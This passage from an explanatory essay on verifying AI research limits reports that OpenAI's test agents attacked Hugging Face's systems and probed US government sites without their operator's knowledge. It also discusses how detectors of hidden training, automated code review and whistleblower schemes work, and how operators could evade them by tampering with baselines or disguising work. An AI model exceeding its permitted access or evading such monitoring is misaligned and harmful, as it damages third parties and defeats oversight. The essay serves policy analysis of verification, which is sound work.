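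Commercial records allow a cruder version of the same check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Export inspectors don't yet use these audits, but the paper describes them as feasible with existing methods. They would show which customers had the chips, but not what they did with them.

Inspectors can check switched-off chips much more easily than running ones, because seals and cameras work on them. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback when inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing. The operator turns the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Partly for this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared data centers than about hidden ones. The fallback is technically sound but politically difficult, since a government would have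 to idle hardware worth billions over an unresolved doubt.

### An experiment with one chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a sensor outside a chip could distinguish declared from undeclared work. He recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and standing idle), and it flagged anything that looked different.

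The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training as well. They scored 97% or 98% in ordinary tests, but one caught only 43% of the training when it was disguised in a way the detector had not been prepared for.

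These are impressive results for one chip and a very small model. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips separately would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine the signals from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that if the recording is incomplete or the operator has tampered with it, the detector can miss hidden training, in some cases without any unusual alarm. Inspectors can test a detector by running known training on the chip, but this does not expose every such failure. He also did not test operators who adapt their disguises to the detector.

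The permitted work in the experiment included no training, so the experiment would suit an agreement that allowed a data center only to run existing models. If the center were also allowed to train medical models, inspectors would need to distinguish that training from prohibited training, which the experiment did not attempt. The experiment also would not have caught an agent that thought about prohibited research and wrote code for it without training a model.

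### Reading what the agents write

Inspectors could look at the content of the work instead. Agents might be easier to supervise this way than Soviet biologists, who could discuss an idea without leaving a trace, because an agent's instructions, code and results all pass through the data center in a form that software can read. Scher also expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems constantly than to monitoring people that way.

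Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. For declared organizations he favours automated methods, such as software that reads agents' inputs and outputs, or an AI system that examines all research code. The reviewing system might report only that a piece of code broke a rule and keep the rest confidential. AI companies already screen their own models' conversations for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. He thinks it would be harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything. Agents or their users might also disguise their work, and the reviewing system has to be competent and trustworthy.

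Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips for methods that nobody has published or declared. A state might develop such a method with a few hidden chips, but it would need more chips to test the method on a large scale, and it would probably want its large declared data centers to make full use of it. The review could catch the method then, though long after the research was done.

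All of this assumes that the agreement defines prohibited research, a question Scher leaves open. A computer can check whether a training run exceeds a size limit, but deciding whether research would make AI more capable requires judgment. A new method for making medical models cheaper to train, for example, might well count as both permitted medical research and prohibited AI research.

### The loss of human witnesses

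Witnesses exposed much of what inspectors and satellites missed at Biopreparat, but inspectors can rely on witnesses only if enough people know about a violation.

If each of n insiders independently has a chance r of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose r, the chance that any one insider reports the work within a year, is 0.01%. This figure is invented. With 10,000 insiders, the chance of at least one report within a year is 63%. With 50, it is 0.5%. Real AI projects fall between these sizes. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers named for three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. With those numbers of insiders, the yearly chance of a report would be about 3%, 5% and 12%, respectively.

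The Soviet record suggests that even these figures are too high for a police state. If the biological program employed 65,000 people (Smithson's figure) throughout the 16 years before its first senior defection, they worked roughly a million person-years. At a rate of 0.01% a year, about a hundred of them should have come forward. A few informants told American intelligence about the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but nobody gave outsiders an inside account of the whole program in that time.

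The formula fails here because it treats every employee as a separate witness who knows enough to report. The Soviet program had four levels of access, so hardly anyone knew that much. Suppose only 100 people (another invented number) could have described the whole program. Over 16 years, that is 1,600 person-years, and at the same rate there would have been an 85% chance that none of them spoke.

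The insiders also lived under the same surveillance and censorship, so whatever kept one of them silent probably kept the others silent too. If every insider independently had a 0.01% chance of reporting each year, a project with 10,000 insiders would have a 63% chance of producing at least one report that year. If instead each insider had a 0.1% chance in one country out of ten, and no chance in the other nine, the average would still be 0.01%, but the project's chance of producing a report would fall to 10%, and adding more staff would barely raise it.

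A whistleblower program can try to change those conditions. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors have secured, always for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out by reporting something. Employees could also check what their employer had declared about their own work. Scher also suggests rewards, which have worked in American financial regulation, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A government would have to accept such a program, and a government that planned to cheat would have reason to refuse it or to choose its staff for loyalty.

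### How far agents have replaced staff

AI research agents reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. Scher writes that such a project needs both experts and chips until AI systems can do research well, and after that it needs only chips. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers, overseers and maintenance technicians. But a technician who replaces a power supply may not know what the chips are computing, much like a Soviet recruit at the lowest level of access.

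Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate the tasks, so they are only a rough indication.

They also measure work rather than jobs. Even if a company with 1,000 researchers needed 26% fewer of them, the yearly chance of a report at the invented rate would fall only from 9.5% to 7.1%, because most of the witnesses would remain. The speed of the change is more worrying than its present size, and a government that wanted secrecy could cut staff much further than a company that only wanted to work faster. The figure that matters for inspectors is the size of the smallest team that could run a prohibited project.

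Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using the agents themselves as witnesses. An agreement could require developers to train them to refuse and report prohibited work. Developers could omit or undo this training, but some people would then know that they had. The Soviet case makes another problem easier to see. If one copy of a model fails to report a violation, the others probably will too, so a thousand copies are not a thousand independent witnesses.

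### How long discovery can take

Operators do not always know what their own agents are doing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

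In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites. The Associated Press dated the probing to the summer, so the public learned of it weeks or months after it happened, though OpenAI may have known sooner.

OpenAI had strong reason to investigate the July attack and full access to its own records, but it still took a week from the end of the attack to identify the agents. In a week, a data center with 100,000 H100s can do about 6 × 10^25 operations, 60 times the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft. Inspectors with less access, facing an operator who did not want them to succeed, could easily take longer. They would also lack the kind of help Hugging Face gave OpenAI, because an experiment that stays inside a declared data center has no victim to report it.
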